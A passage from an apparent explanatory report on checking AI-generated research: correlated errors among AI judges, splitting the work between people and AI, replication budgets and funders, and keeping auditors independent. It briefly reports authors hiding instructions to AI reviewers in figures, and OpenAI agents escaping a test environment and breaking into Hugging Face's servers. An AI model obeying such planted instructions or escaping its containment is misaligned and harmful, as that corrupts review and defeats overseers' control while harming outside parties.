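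Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure of similarity and also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no sign that judges preferred answers from their own model family after adjusting for answer quality. Shared mistakes seem to be a better-established problem than bias towards similar models.

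The 2026 measurements are closer to what the formula needs. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.24 between different models judging which of two answers was better. If q is 20 percent, two checkers with that correlation would both miss about 8 percent of errors, twice the share that two independent checkers would miss. The ten judges in the paper's main test provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Kohli found that nine leading models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes.

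*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but these figures are harder to interpret. If three forecasters all give coin tosses a 50 percent chance of heads, their errors correlate perfectly even though none of them has made a mistake. Some of the answers had probably also leaked into the models' training data.

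The best evidence on research papers comes from a December study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, described in Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #20* (2026). Eight models from different families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. Together they failed to mention 33 to 47 percent of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, and their ratings matched human reviewers' ratings about as well as those of two or three other human reviewers would. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. The study treats human reviews as the standard, so some of the weaknesses the models left out may not have been real.

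All of these figures compare one checker with another. For AI-generated findings, the overlap between the checker and the model that produced them matters at least as much. A model that reviews its own work before publication will tend to leave only the errors it can't detect. A checker that finds 99 percent of known errors may do far worse on these, particularly if it is built on the same model. A team could measure this by recording every error that people or laboratories later discover in AI-generated findings, then testing its AI checkers on those errors.

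### Dividing the work

People do the least work when AI screens every finding and they rule only on those it flags. Suppose 300 of 1,000 findings are wrong. The AI flags 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the sound ones, so people examine 310 findings instead of 1,000. They never see the other 60 wrong findings, which make up about 9 percent of those the AI passed. Randomly checking 50 of the passed findings would catch about four of those 60 on average.

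People may also miss errors that the AI did flag, because it flags so much else. The Economist had the research-verification firm Refine check 100 recent papers from top economics journals, mainly with AI, and according to Cowen's extract this raised 4,158 issues. One paper in ten had a grave error. If each of those papers had two grave errors, only about one flag in 200 would point to one. Ranking the flags doesn't help enough yet. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) generated 256 possible concerns for each of ten papers. These covered about 79 percent of the issues in the original reviews, weighted by seriousness. Choosing the best 32 concerns would have kept all of that coverage, but the automatic methods kept only 40 to 44 percent.

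Authors can also try to game the screening. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) mentions cases in which authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in published figures. Simple programs with fixed rules are harder to manipulate this way, and they don't share a language model's blind spots. In a small test of seven defective and nine sound pieces of AI research, *VeriLoop* (2026) reports that fixed rules caught five of the defects at no cost, one of them by luck, and an AI auditor then caught the other two. A Lean proof checker is the extreme case of a fixed-rule program. A team should run such programs first wherever they exist.

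Having people check first and AI second, as in the unassisted first pass described earlier, suits the strengths of each. An experiment by Alexis Akira Toda on economic theory, also cited in Cowen's extract, found that AI makes it easier to test a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who locates it. Once a person has listed their doubts, the AI could search the code and logs for evidence on each one. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) reports that scientists who could question an AI auditor about a research record found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. The manual group had only the paper and code, so some of that gain may have come from the fuller record. Checking in this order would mostly miss errors in findings that nobody had time to read, so it is best for findings with a lot at stake.

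Models from rival developers can also check one another. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used Claude to analyze 11,718 economics working papers and ChatGPT to replicate the analysis independently. This costs little and protects against errors specific to one company's models, but models from different companies may still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared just as many errors as one from the same family. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the defects reported by different models overlapped by 37 to 46 percent, somewhat less than the 52 percent overlap between two reviews by the same model. A team should therefore choose its pair of models by measuring which errors each one misses, not by developer.

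Rival models are most useful when they disagree, because at least one must be wrong and a person can find out which. Agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. In the study by Wei and colleagues, nine AI adjudicators who had read only AI reviews unanimously recommended a paper that the conference had rejected. When they read the human reviews instead, most agreed with the conference. If two models agree on an important claim, the team should still test it against data that neither model produced.

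None of these arrangements covers experiments that need a laboratory. For Anthropic's enzyme system, two rival models could each redo the whole analysis from the genomes, but neither could infect fresh bacteria and measure the RNA without laboratory equipment. Even PaperBenchX, which covers chemistry and biology, uses only computer simulations.

Torres (2026) notes in *No. 023* that a Google system described in August runs whole research cycles and operates laboratory equipment. A robot could eventually do the enzyme experiment, perhaps more consistently than a human researcher. But if the same model planned the original experiment and the repeat, both could leave out the same control. A bench scientist should therefore choose the controls before reading the AI's protocol.

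## What the work costs and who could pay

Laboratory work, which AI can't yet take over, is also the most expensive part of checking. Repeating the experiments in one biology paper costs about 300 times as much as rerunning the code behind one social science paper.

### Prices for different kinds of check

Nobody seems to have published an average cost for reproducing a social science paper. In the experiment with 103 teams, a human-only team needed roughly four hours of combined labour to reproduce the selected results, which costs about $250 at an assumed $60 an hour. The whole team's seven-hour day, including the search for coding errors and the robustness tests, costs $1,260 at the same rate.

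Paid error review costs a little more. ERROR's budget works out at 2,500 francs per planned review, though its slow start means the real figure could be much higher. The Red Team Challenge spent $1,660 on fees and rewards for a single manuscript, not counting the organisers' time.

For new behavioural studies, the best guide to cost is SCORE, a project that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded with a $7.6 million grant. In an October 2026 article for Reason, Aaron Brown divides the grant by the 164 papers whose claims the project replicated and gets less than $50,000 per paper. The average is about $46,000, which is probably too high because SCORE did much besides replication. Costs also vary widely, since an online survey costs far less than a trial in schools.

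The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology spent an average of $52,574 per paper. In *How Much Should We Spend on Scientific Replication?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Jordan Dworkin puts the figure at about $75,000 after including administration and donated supplies. The project had expected to spend much less, starting with $1.3 million from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and a target of 50 papers, or $26,000 each. By 2018 it had cut the target to 18, according to Kwon's *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*.

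### A year's work for $3 million

The table divides an invented budget of $3 million among checks in several fields. Each price includes the checkers' time. The price of a reproduction covers the seven-hour day plus about 12 hours for contacting the authors and writing the report. The mathematics price covers two specialists for a month at $15,000 each, which is about how long Anthropic's researchers needed to check the AES attack. The core staff choose findings, deal with authors, rule on objections and publish the reports.

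| Item | Assumed price | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social science paper: rerun, code reading and robustness tests | $2,000 | 150 | $300,000 |
| Paid error review in psychology or medicine | $3,500 | 60 | $210,000 |
| Result in mathematics or cryptography | $30,000 | 10 | $300,000 |
| New behavioural study | $46,000 | 8 | $368,000 |
| Laboratory repeat of one biology paper | $75,000 | 12 | $900,000 |
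| Core staff | $175,000 | 4 | $700,000 |
| Reserve for overruns | | | $222,000 |

This budget buys 240 checks, but the 20 that need new data take 61 percent of the money spent on checking. Twelve biology papers are enough to catch some expensive mistakes but far too few to estimate an error rate. If four of them failed, the 95 percent Wilson interval would run from 14 to 61 percent. The laboratory price comes from a project that ended in 2020, and if costs have risen by 30 percent since then, the same $900,000 pays for nine papers instead of twelve.

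The delay may be harder to manage than the price. At the cancer project's pace, a team that started replicating 12 papers a year would wait almost four years for a typical result and have about 45 replications under way at once. A three-year grant would run out before most of the laboratory results arrived.

### Would new research be a better use of the money?

Money spent checking old results can't fund new ones. IFP tries to determine when a replication is worthwhile by taking the research money a failed replication would save and dividing it by the replication's cost. A ratio above 1 means the replication does more good than new research would.

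For example, a three-year-old biology paper might have a 20 percent chance of being wrong and be expected to attract 200 citations in its first 15 years.

1. About 22 percent of those citations have already happened, which leaves 156.
2. A failed replication reduces citations by about 10 percent in the first year and 35 percent after a few years, so it prevents roughly 47.
3. Most citations hardly influence the paper that makes them. After weighting for influence, the 47 represent about 1.7 papers' worth of misdirected research.
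4. A new paper funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) costs about $300,000, so the saving is $510,000 if the finding is wrong. Multiplying by the 20 percent chance gives $102,000.
5. Dividing by the $75,000 cost of the replication gives 1.36.

An ordinary paper, with 50 expected citations and an 11 percent chance of being wrong, scores 0.16. A paper with 600 expected citations and a one in three chance of being wrong scores 7.77. The score of 1.36 falls to 0.71 if the replication comes six years after publication instead of three. IFP estimates that about 7 percent of NIH-funded papers would score above 1.5. Replicating them would cost $675 million a year, or 1.4 percent of the agency's budget. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has called for spending at least 20 percent on replication.

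The objection therefore holds for most papers, but not for an important minority. *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less* reaches a similar view using a model that compares two policies. Under one, authors replicate every finding before publishing it. Under the other, they publish first and the community replicates only the few findings that interest it.

Defenders of replication think this kind of accounting leaves too much out. Buck (2024), in *New Article in Harvard Data Science Review*, argues that direct replications are essential to progress because without them scientists are much less able to tell which earlier results to rely on. Davis-Stober (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, notes the stronger view that discovery without replication may have negative value if it leads others to build on a mistake. The Good Science Project, an American group that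 campaigns for better science funding, published a reply to the IFP model pointing out that confirming a very influential study is also valuable, and that more data would narrow the uncertainty about an effect's size. The model counts only wasted research, so it also omits patients who receive a treatment that doesn't work.

The weakest input in IFP's calculation is the chance that a finding is wrong, which it put at 11 percent. IFP took that figure from the Institute for Replication's reports on 110 studies, in which 3.5 percent of papers had their conclusions overturned and another 16.5 percent had them substantially weakened. It counted half of the weakened papers as wrong. Those checks mostly reanalysed existing data, so the share of laboratory findings that are wrong could be higher, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI-generated findings.

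AI may also make follow-up papers cheaper, so a warning would save less money. If the average cost of a follow-up paper fell to $75,000 while the cost of a laboratory repeat stayed the same, the score of 1.36 would fall to 0.34. This would weaken the case for expensive checks on findings that lead only to more computer work. Findings that lead to animal studies or clinical trials would be much less affected.

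### What funders have tried

The Dutch Research Council was the first national funder to offer grants for replication, according to *How Research Funders Can Support Replication*, written by three of its staff (Bruine, Hillebrink and Man, 2026). The psychologist Daniël Lakens had proposed the idea and, by his account, reminded the council that the law required it to improve the quality of research as well as to stimulate new work (Lakens, 2016). About four years later, the council set aside €3 million over three years for the grants.

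The first round funded nine projects with about €1 million. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, one examined whether thyroid hormones affect premature birth and another whether young people who try e-cigarettes are more likely to start smoking. In the latest round, in December 2025, 27 researchers shared €5.2 million, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). Their subjects range from honesty to the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle. The average grant has risen from about €110,000 to €190,000, well above the prices in the worked budget, although the projects are too varied for a fair comparison.

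In *Replication studies in the Netherlands* (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024), some of the researchers who received this money report that they often had to improve on the original study, even when that meant departing from its protocol. A funder that insists on exact copies may therefore pay to repeat a known mistake. The Dutch programme has lasted a decade despite changing fashions, which is encouraging, but it funds researchers who each apply for one project and doesn't keep a team together between projects.

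NIH has had more trouble. Its earlier scheme asked scientists to volunteer their own studies for replication and capped the cost at $50,000. Scientists have little reason to volunteer their shakiest work, and those who took part could block the release of the results. Good Science Project's *A Tentative Venture into Replication at NIH* criticises that rule because it hides the failures the public most needs to know about. NIH's *R3PEATS Program* (2026) lists eight completed replication projects, all by one contract laboratory, among the results of the agency's past efforts.

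The January 2026 version of NIH's *R3PEATS* proposed a much larger plan, which asked for $175 million over five years, including $100 million for centres that would repeat important biomedical studies. The agency's advisory council decided the plan wasn't ready for a vote. In May, NIH's *R3PEATS* (2026) reduced the total to $161.71 million and the centres' share to $74.4 million. The slides for the May meeting listed testing AI models on new data as one possible use of the centres, which is the closest any of these public programmes came to paying for checks on AI-generated findings.

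The version NIH announced in September has $174 million and no replication centres. Reason reports that the money goes to networks, small projects on research rigour, awards for scholars, staff, and $45 million for "multi-team triangulation", with nothing earmarked for replicating published findings. Brown concludes that the plan will not check anything. That may be too strong, because triangulation usually means several teams study the same question in different ways, which could expose a false finding without anyone repeating the original experiment. But triangulation would be a poor substitute for directly testing a particular claim.

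Brown blames the council, which is made up largely of NIH-funded researchers. Members worried in May that a small group would choose the targets and that replications might reopen settled questions. The minutes of the January meeting, NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2026), suggest more varied motives. Karen Johnston, a neurologist on the council, complained that only select groups would get to have their work replicated, which doesn't sound like fear of being checked. Johnston also thought scientists avoid replication because it is costly and earns little academic credit, and that more training wouldn't help. Whatever the motives, a replication team's budget is at risk if the scientists it might check can influence the funder.

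DARPA found it easier to fund replications, perhaps because it doesn't depend on the goodwill of social scientists. It funded SCORE to find out whether the credibility of research could be assessed automatically, and needed replications to check the assessments. A funder with a practical use for replication results has a good reason to pay for them, though that reason may disappear when the project ends.

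Private donors have filled some of the gaps. In Undark's *Go Forth and Replicate* (2017), a senior NIH official said that public money was less necessary in the United States because foundations had stepped in, a claim the magazine's columnist doubted. *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust* (Klemin, 2025) describes a $120 million fund from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and other donors. Improving how scientists do research is only one of the fund's aims. The proposal closest to a standing team, *Solving the replication crisis FTX proposal*, asked the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX to pay for a full-time "red team" that would replicate new social science, with Abel Brodeur as a co-applicant. The donor turned it down, and FTX collapsed in 2022.

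No public or private fund appears to be reserved for verifying AI-generated findings.

### Automating the cheap checks

Brodeur and Barbarioli propose making the cheapest checks routine. A journal would run each submitted paper through an automated system before publication. One AI agent would extract the paper's results, another would run the authors' code, a third would look for coding errors and odd data, and a fourth would try reasonable changes to the analysis. The system would then give each part of the analysis a green, amber or red badge. Editors and authors would see the badges first, and readers would see them if the journal published the paper.

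The pilot would cost $10 million over three years. The US National Science Foundation would pay $3 million a year, and the government would supply $1 million in cloud computing credits. The system would start with 2,500 papers from 50 journals in the first year and reach 15,000 papers by the third, at a planned cost of about $670 each. Most of that would presumably pay for building the software, so later papers should cost less. Federal agencies would accept the badges in grant reports from the second year and require them from the third.

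The proposal depends on volunteer graduate students for quality control. If the system flagged 78 percent of papers, as the economics workflow did, people would have to review 11,700 of them. Paying someone $60 an hour to spend two hours on each would cost about $1.4 million. The pilot's budget could cover this and probably should, because a red badge could seriously damage an author's career.

The proposal covers only computational research. After three years, publishers would pay for premium features and universities would contribute computing. This arrangement could work for software that costs little to run, but it wouldn't pay for repeating experiments. A replication team could use the badges to choose its targets and save its money for checks that need people or a laboratory.

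### Comparing the sources of money

The table shows what each source could provide for a team that needs $3 million a year. The figure for AI labs' revenue is invented.

| Source | Stability | Possible scale | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | Usually three to five years | A few million dollars a year | May end before laboratory results arrive |
| Fixed share of a research budget | Until politicians change it | 0.1 percent of NIH's budget is $47 million a year | Politicians may influence the targets |
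| Endowment | Indefinite | $75 million yields $3 million a year at 4 percent | Needs a very large gift |
| Journal fees | While journals agree to pay | $23 for each of 130,000 NIH-funded papers a year yields $3 million | Journals may prefer lenient checkers |
| Bounties | One check at a time | Thousands of dollars per finding | Can't support permanent staff |
| Compulsory levy on AI labs | Until the law changes | 0.01 percent of $100 billion in revenue yields $10 million | Needs a law that labs may oppose |

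Grants are the easiest funding to get and suit equipment or a trial period. They are a bad way to pay for individual checks, because a traditional application takes 8 to 20 months, according to IFP, and a replication loses much of its value in that time. A team with steady funding could start the week a finding came out. IFP suggests that NIH could instead fund several specialist organisations, since no single one knows every field well enough, and let them choose the studies.

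A fixed share of a research budget would provide large and fairly predictable funding, but a government could use it to attack findings it dislikes. Axios' *New friction surfaces over replicating research* (2025) reported that when Kennedy and NIH's future director began promoting replication, some people warned that repeating accepted studies could undermine science for political gain. An endowment offers the best protection from this, since no one can cut the budget after an unwelcome report. But it also removes a useful pressure to do good work, because the team would receive its income either way.

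Bounties are more useful for choosing targets than for paying wages. IFP suggests letting scientists allocate money from a common fund to the findings they most want replicated, which would reveal doubts they now share only in private. Companies that plan to use a finding also have reason to pay for checking it. Bruine and colleagues recall that the drug company Amgen investigated 53 breakthrough papers before committing money to them and could confirm only six. But Amgen didn't have to disclose which papers had failed.

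A levy on AI labs is arguably the fairest way to fund the work, because the labs create much of the need for extra checking and can afford it. The levy should depend on a lab's revenue, because a charge per finding would encourage labs to publish fewer results, or to let customers publish them without mentioning the model. The money would have to go to a public fund that the labs don't control, since they would be paying for checks on their own work. Universities and small companies that use the models would pay nothing directly, though the labs might pass on some of the cost in their prices.

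Since no such levy exists, the first team would probably need funding from a foundation. Five years at $3 million a year would cost $15 million. At the cancer project's pace, the team would finish its first laboratory repeats with about a year of funding left. It would need to start seeking permanent funding well before then, using its cheaper checks as evidence that it was worth keeping.

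## Keeping the teams independent of the labs they check

An AI lab could easily afford the permanent funding a replication team needs, and might well offer it, because outside checks make the lab's findings more credible. Taking the money would expose the team to *capture*, in which a checker comes to serve the interests of those it checks. Capture can also happen without payment or bad intentions.

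### How capture works

A lab that pays a team directly influences it mainly through the team's hope of another contract. Suppose a lab provides $600,000 of a team's $3 million budget, enough to employ three people. The team's director knows they could lose their jobs if the contract ends. Even if nobody at the lab asks for a favourable verdict, the director may interpret a borderline result more kindly without noticing.

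A lab can have the same influence over a team it has never paid if it controls the model, logs or computing power the team needs. After a harsh report, the lab can go from answering requests within two days to answering them within six weeks, and blame the delay on a busy legal department. It can also stop providing free computing power in the middle of a project.

A lab that submits only its strongest findings may not need to influence the checkers, like the lab in the earlier example that released 100 of its model's 1,000 findings.

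Some confidentiality terms are reasonable, such as those that protect patients' records. But if the terms let a lab veto publication, it can release the favourable reports and hold back the rest, and outsiders can't tell whether a missing report was suppressed or never commissioned.

The prospect of a job at the lab probably matters most to young checkers on short contracts. Shares in the lab create a more direct conflict, since an unfavorable verdict could cost the checker money. Betting against the shares creates the opposite conflict, so a team should ban both. Disclosure helps readers judge such ties. The economics workflow paper by Schwartz and colleagues states on its title page that Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists its members' employers but not their investments.

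Fear of retaliation can change a report before anyone has made a threat. A team may drop a justified accusation because it can't afford a lawsuit, and a lab's employees may stop answering questions if they think it could cost them their jobs.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on preventing capture comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the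 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative on 473 plants over two years, working with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly selected about half the plants for a system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
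2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of the average audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

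The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, engineers made unannounced visits to a sample of those plants too.

Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found on their visits that 59 percent did. The auditors had reported readings just under the limit for 73 percent of plants, where a false reading is less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

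The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at plants in the new system, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. But the new system didn't end false reporting. Its auditors put 39 percent of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

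About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes this as a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, but the paper found a clear reduction only in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them.

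Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but every auditor in the new system started receiving it at the same time. The researchers also warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors, which a two-year experiment would be unlikely to reveal.

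Gujarat began assigning auditors at random in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor and the plant pays a fixed fee. India's national rules of 2025 are less clear about payment. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that they require random selection, forbid gifts, and exclude auditors with financial, family or consulting ties to a project. But according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), companies can also hire auditors themselves, and the rules don't address the conflict of interest this creates.

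### What would work in science

A replication team could copy the random assignment and the central pool almost unchanged. A coordinator would draw checkers at random from those with the right skills and no ties to the lab, and pay them the same regardless of what they found. The fee has to cover the cost of the work. If repeating a laboratory experiment costs $75,000 and the team offers $40,000, the checkers will probably leave out a control.

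Back-checks are practical for desk work but expensive in the laboratory. Repeating 20 percent of the checks in the $3 million budget described earlier would cost about $416,000, nearly twice the budget's reserve. Only $60,000 of that would go to redoing 30 of the 150 social science checks. For biology, the team could save money by having outsiders re-examine the raw data and remeasure stored samples instead.

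Accuracy pay is the hardest part to transfer from Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet again a few days later. Two careful laboratories can disagree about how much RNA a phage produces, and paying checkers for agreement would reward them for guessing each other's answers and for making the same errors. A team should therefore limit bonuses to cases with a known answer, like the planted errors discussed earlier.

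Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the experiment's first year, and they could do much the same work. Few people know phage reverse transcriptases well, and many of them are probably friends or rivals, so choosing randomly from four such people offers little protection. The team could add specialists from a neighbouring field, who have less at stake but might miss more.

The largest difference is legal force. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet about 30 percent of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a typical year, some because they had closed or the rules no longer applied to them. There were signs that the dirtiest plants were especially likely not to submit one under the old system. No regulator can close an AI lab for refusing to have an enzyme finding checked, so selective participation would probably be a bigger problem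 in science.

### Lessons from finance

Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two credit-rating agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. One would expect this if fees influenced the ratings, though the comparison wasn't randomised.

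They also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of complex debt products. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had people who could recognise the risk, but they didn't set the ratings. A replication team should therefore not let whoever negotiates with a lab help decide the verdicts.

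Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the rating agencies began requiring payment up front. This makes their fee depend less on the rating they give, but a company unhappy with its rating can still take its next bond to another agency.

Financial auditing had its own crisis when the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audit. The act created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. To slow the exchange of staff between audit firms and their clients, the act also barred a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief had worked on its audit at that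 firm within the previous year.

Three former heads of the US financial regulator also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. To end this, Congress would have had to change a large industry's business model. A new replication team has no such business to protect, so it can require from the start that whoever pays for a check doesn't choose the checker.

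### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of them, when earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained in an online forum that the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the funding. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* puts the number of mathematicians at more than 60.

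Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing as a holdout set. Epoch says it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before launching the benchmark in November and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. But it also says that the contract would have let it tell contributors an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have been more open with them. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised.

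In OpenAI's defence, customers usually own work they commission, and the contract left Epoch free to test any model and publish the results. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters in the forum discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted that promise in writing, because breaking a binding agreement would be legally riskier.

None of this shows that the score was wrong. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported it accurately but wrote that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without testing the model on the holdout set. Epoch also doesn't seem to have become lenient, since it was hard on OpenAI's model in its 2026 test of AI research agents. But readers couldn't take the funding into account on the day of the announcement because the contract had kept it secret. For future projects,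 Epoch has promised to disclose from the start who the sponsors are and what data they can access.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three people from its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

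OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company also described a pattern of misconduct but didn't give details.

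The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and partly from one another. Korbak says he was told, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and he says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the researchers say they fear the company will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access.

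The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, and a company has to be able to enforce its rules on confidential information. The dismissals came after METR's report, so they can't have changed what METR published. They could still affect the next investigation, because employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong may decide it's safest to tell outsiders as little as possible.

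A replication team would depend on the same kind of employee. Someone at the lab has to explain what a column in a log means or mention that a second log exists. To protect these employees, the lab and the team could sign a list of the topics and records that named employees may discuss, and the lab could agree not to punish them for discussing anything on it. Any later accusation could then be checked against the list, rather than depending on two people's memories of a conversation.

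### Auditors under the White House Accord

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the same date, each company must form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum standards for those controls in place, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

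These auditors will examine how the companies control their models, not whether the models' scientific findings are true. The companies will also hire the auditors, much as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. That may change, because the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, a rule that someone other than the company assigns the auditor would probably help more than another deadline.

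### After a negative verdict

Reporting a serious error in someone's research can be expensive. In 2023 the behavioural scientist Francesca Gino sued Harvard University and the three professors behind the blog Data Colada for at least $25 million. The bloggers had published evidence that data in four of her papers were fraudulent, which Gino denied. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' defence. About 13 months after Gino sued, a judge dismissed the defamation claims, largely because the posts had set out the facts behind their conclusions. Critics without that financial support might have withdrawn the posts rather than pay for a defence.

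By the judge's reasoning, a report that shows its data and code and states that "these 12 genomes are missing" is easier to defend than one that accuses the lab of hiding them. The Defamation Act 2013 in England and Wales goes further, protecting scientific statements in academic journals if the editor and at least one independent expert have reviewed their merit and the author didn't act with malice. A team could submit its harshest verdicts to a journal to get this protection, though this would cause some delay. It would also need legal insurance, since even a lawsuit it won could use up much of its budget.

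Employees who help the team have less certain protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, but telling a replication team about a doubtful gene count might not qualify.

Even a verdict that survives all this may have little effect. Paul von Hippel (2022) tracked citations to 98 psychology papers retested in the large 2015 replication project. A failed replication reduced a paper's citations by only 5 to 9 percent compared with a successful one, a difference that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that only 12 percent of later citations to papers that had failed to replicate acknowledged the failure.

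These figures weaken the economic case for replication. The Institute for Progress's model assumes that a failed replication eventually reduces a paper's citations by about 35 percent. If the true figure were 7 percent throughout, the score for the model's example of a worthwhile biology replication would fall from 1.36 to about 0.3, below the break-even score of 1. But both citation studies cover findings made by people, mostly in psychology and economics, and a company deciding whether to pay for a drug trial would presumably read more carefully than someone adding a reference. Even so, a team should budget for publicizing its verdicts. It could ask journals and preprint servers to link each verdict to the original paper, and write directly to anyone planning to build on a failed finding.

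### A charter for the team

The table turns these lessons into rules that a team could adopt before accepting any money. The numbers in it are suggestions.

| Safeguard | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A coordinator outside the lab draws qualified checkers at random | Tested in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Money | A common pool pays a flat fee, whatever the verdict | Tested in Gujarat as part of a package |
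| Access | The lab agrees in writing to supply data, code, logs and model access within 30 days, and protects staff who help | Proposed after the OpenAI dispute |
| Publication | The lab has 30 days to reply and no veto; an outside arbiter decides what to keep secret | Proposed |
| Cooling-off | Checkers can't work for a lab for a year after judging its findings | Borrowed from rules for financial auditors |
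| Disclosure | The team publishes contracts, funders, employers, investments and data access before starting | Inferred from FrontierMath |
| Checks on the checkers | Outsiders redo a random share of desk checks and insert papers with known answers | Adapted from Gujarat's back-checks |

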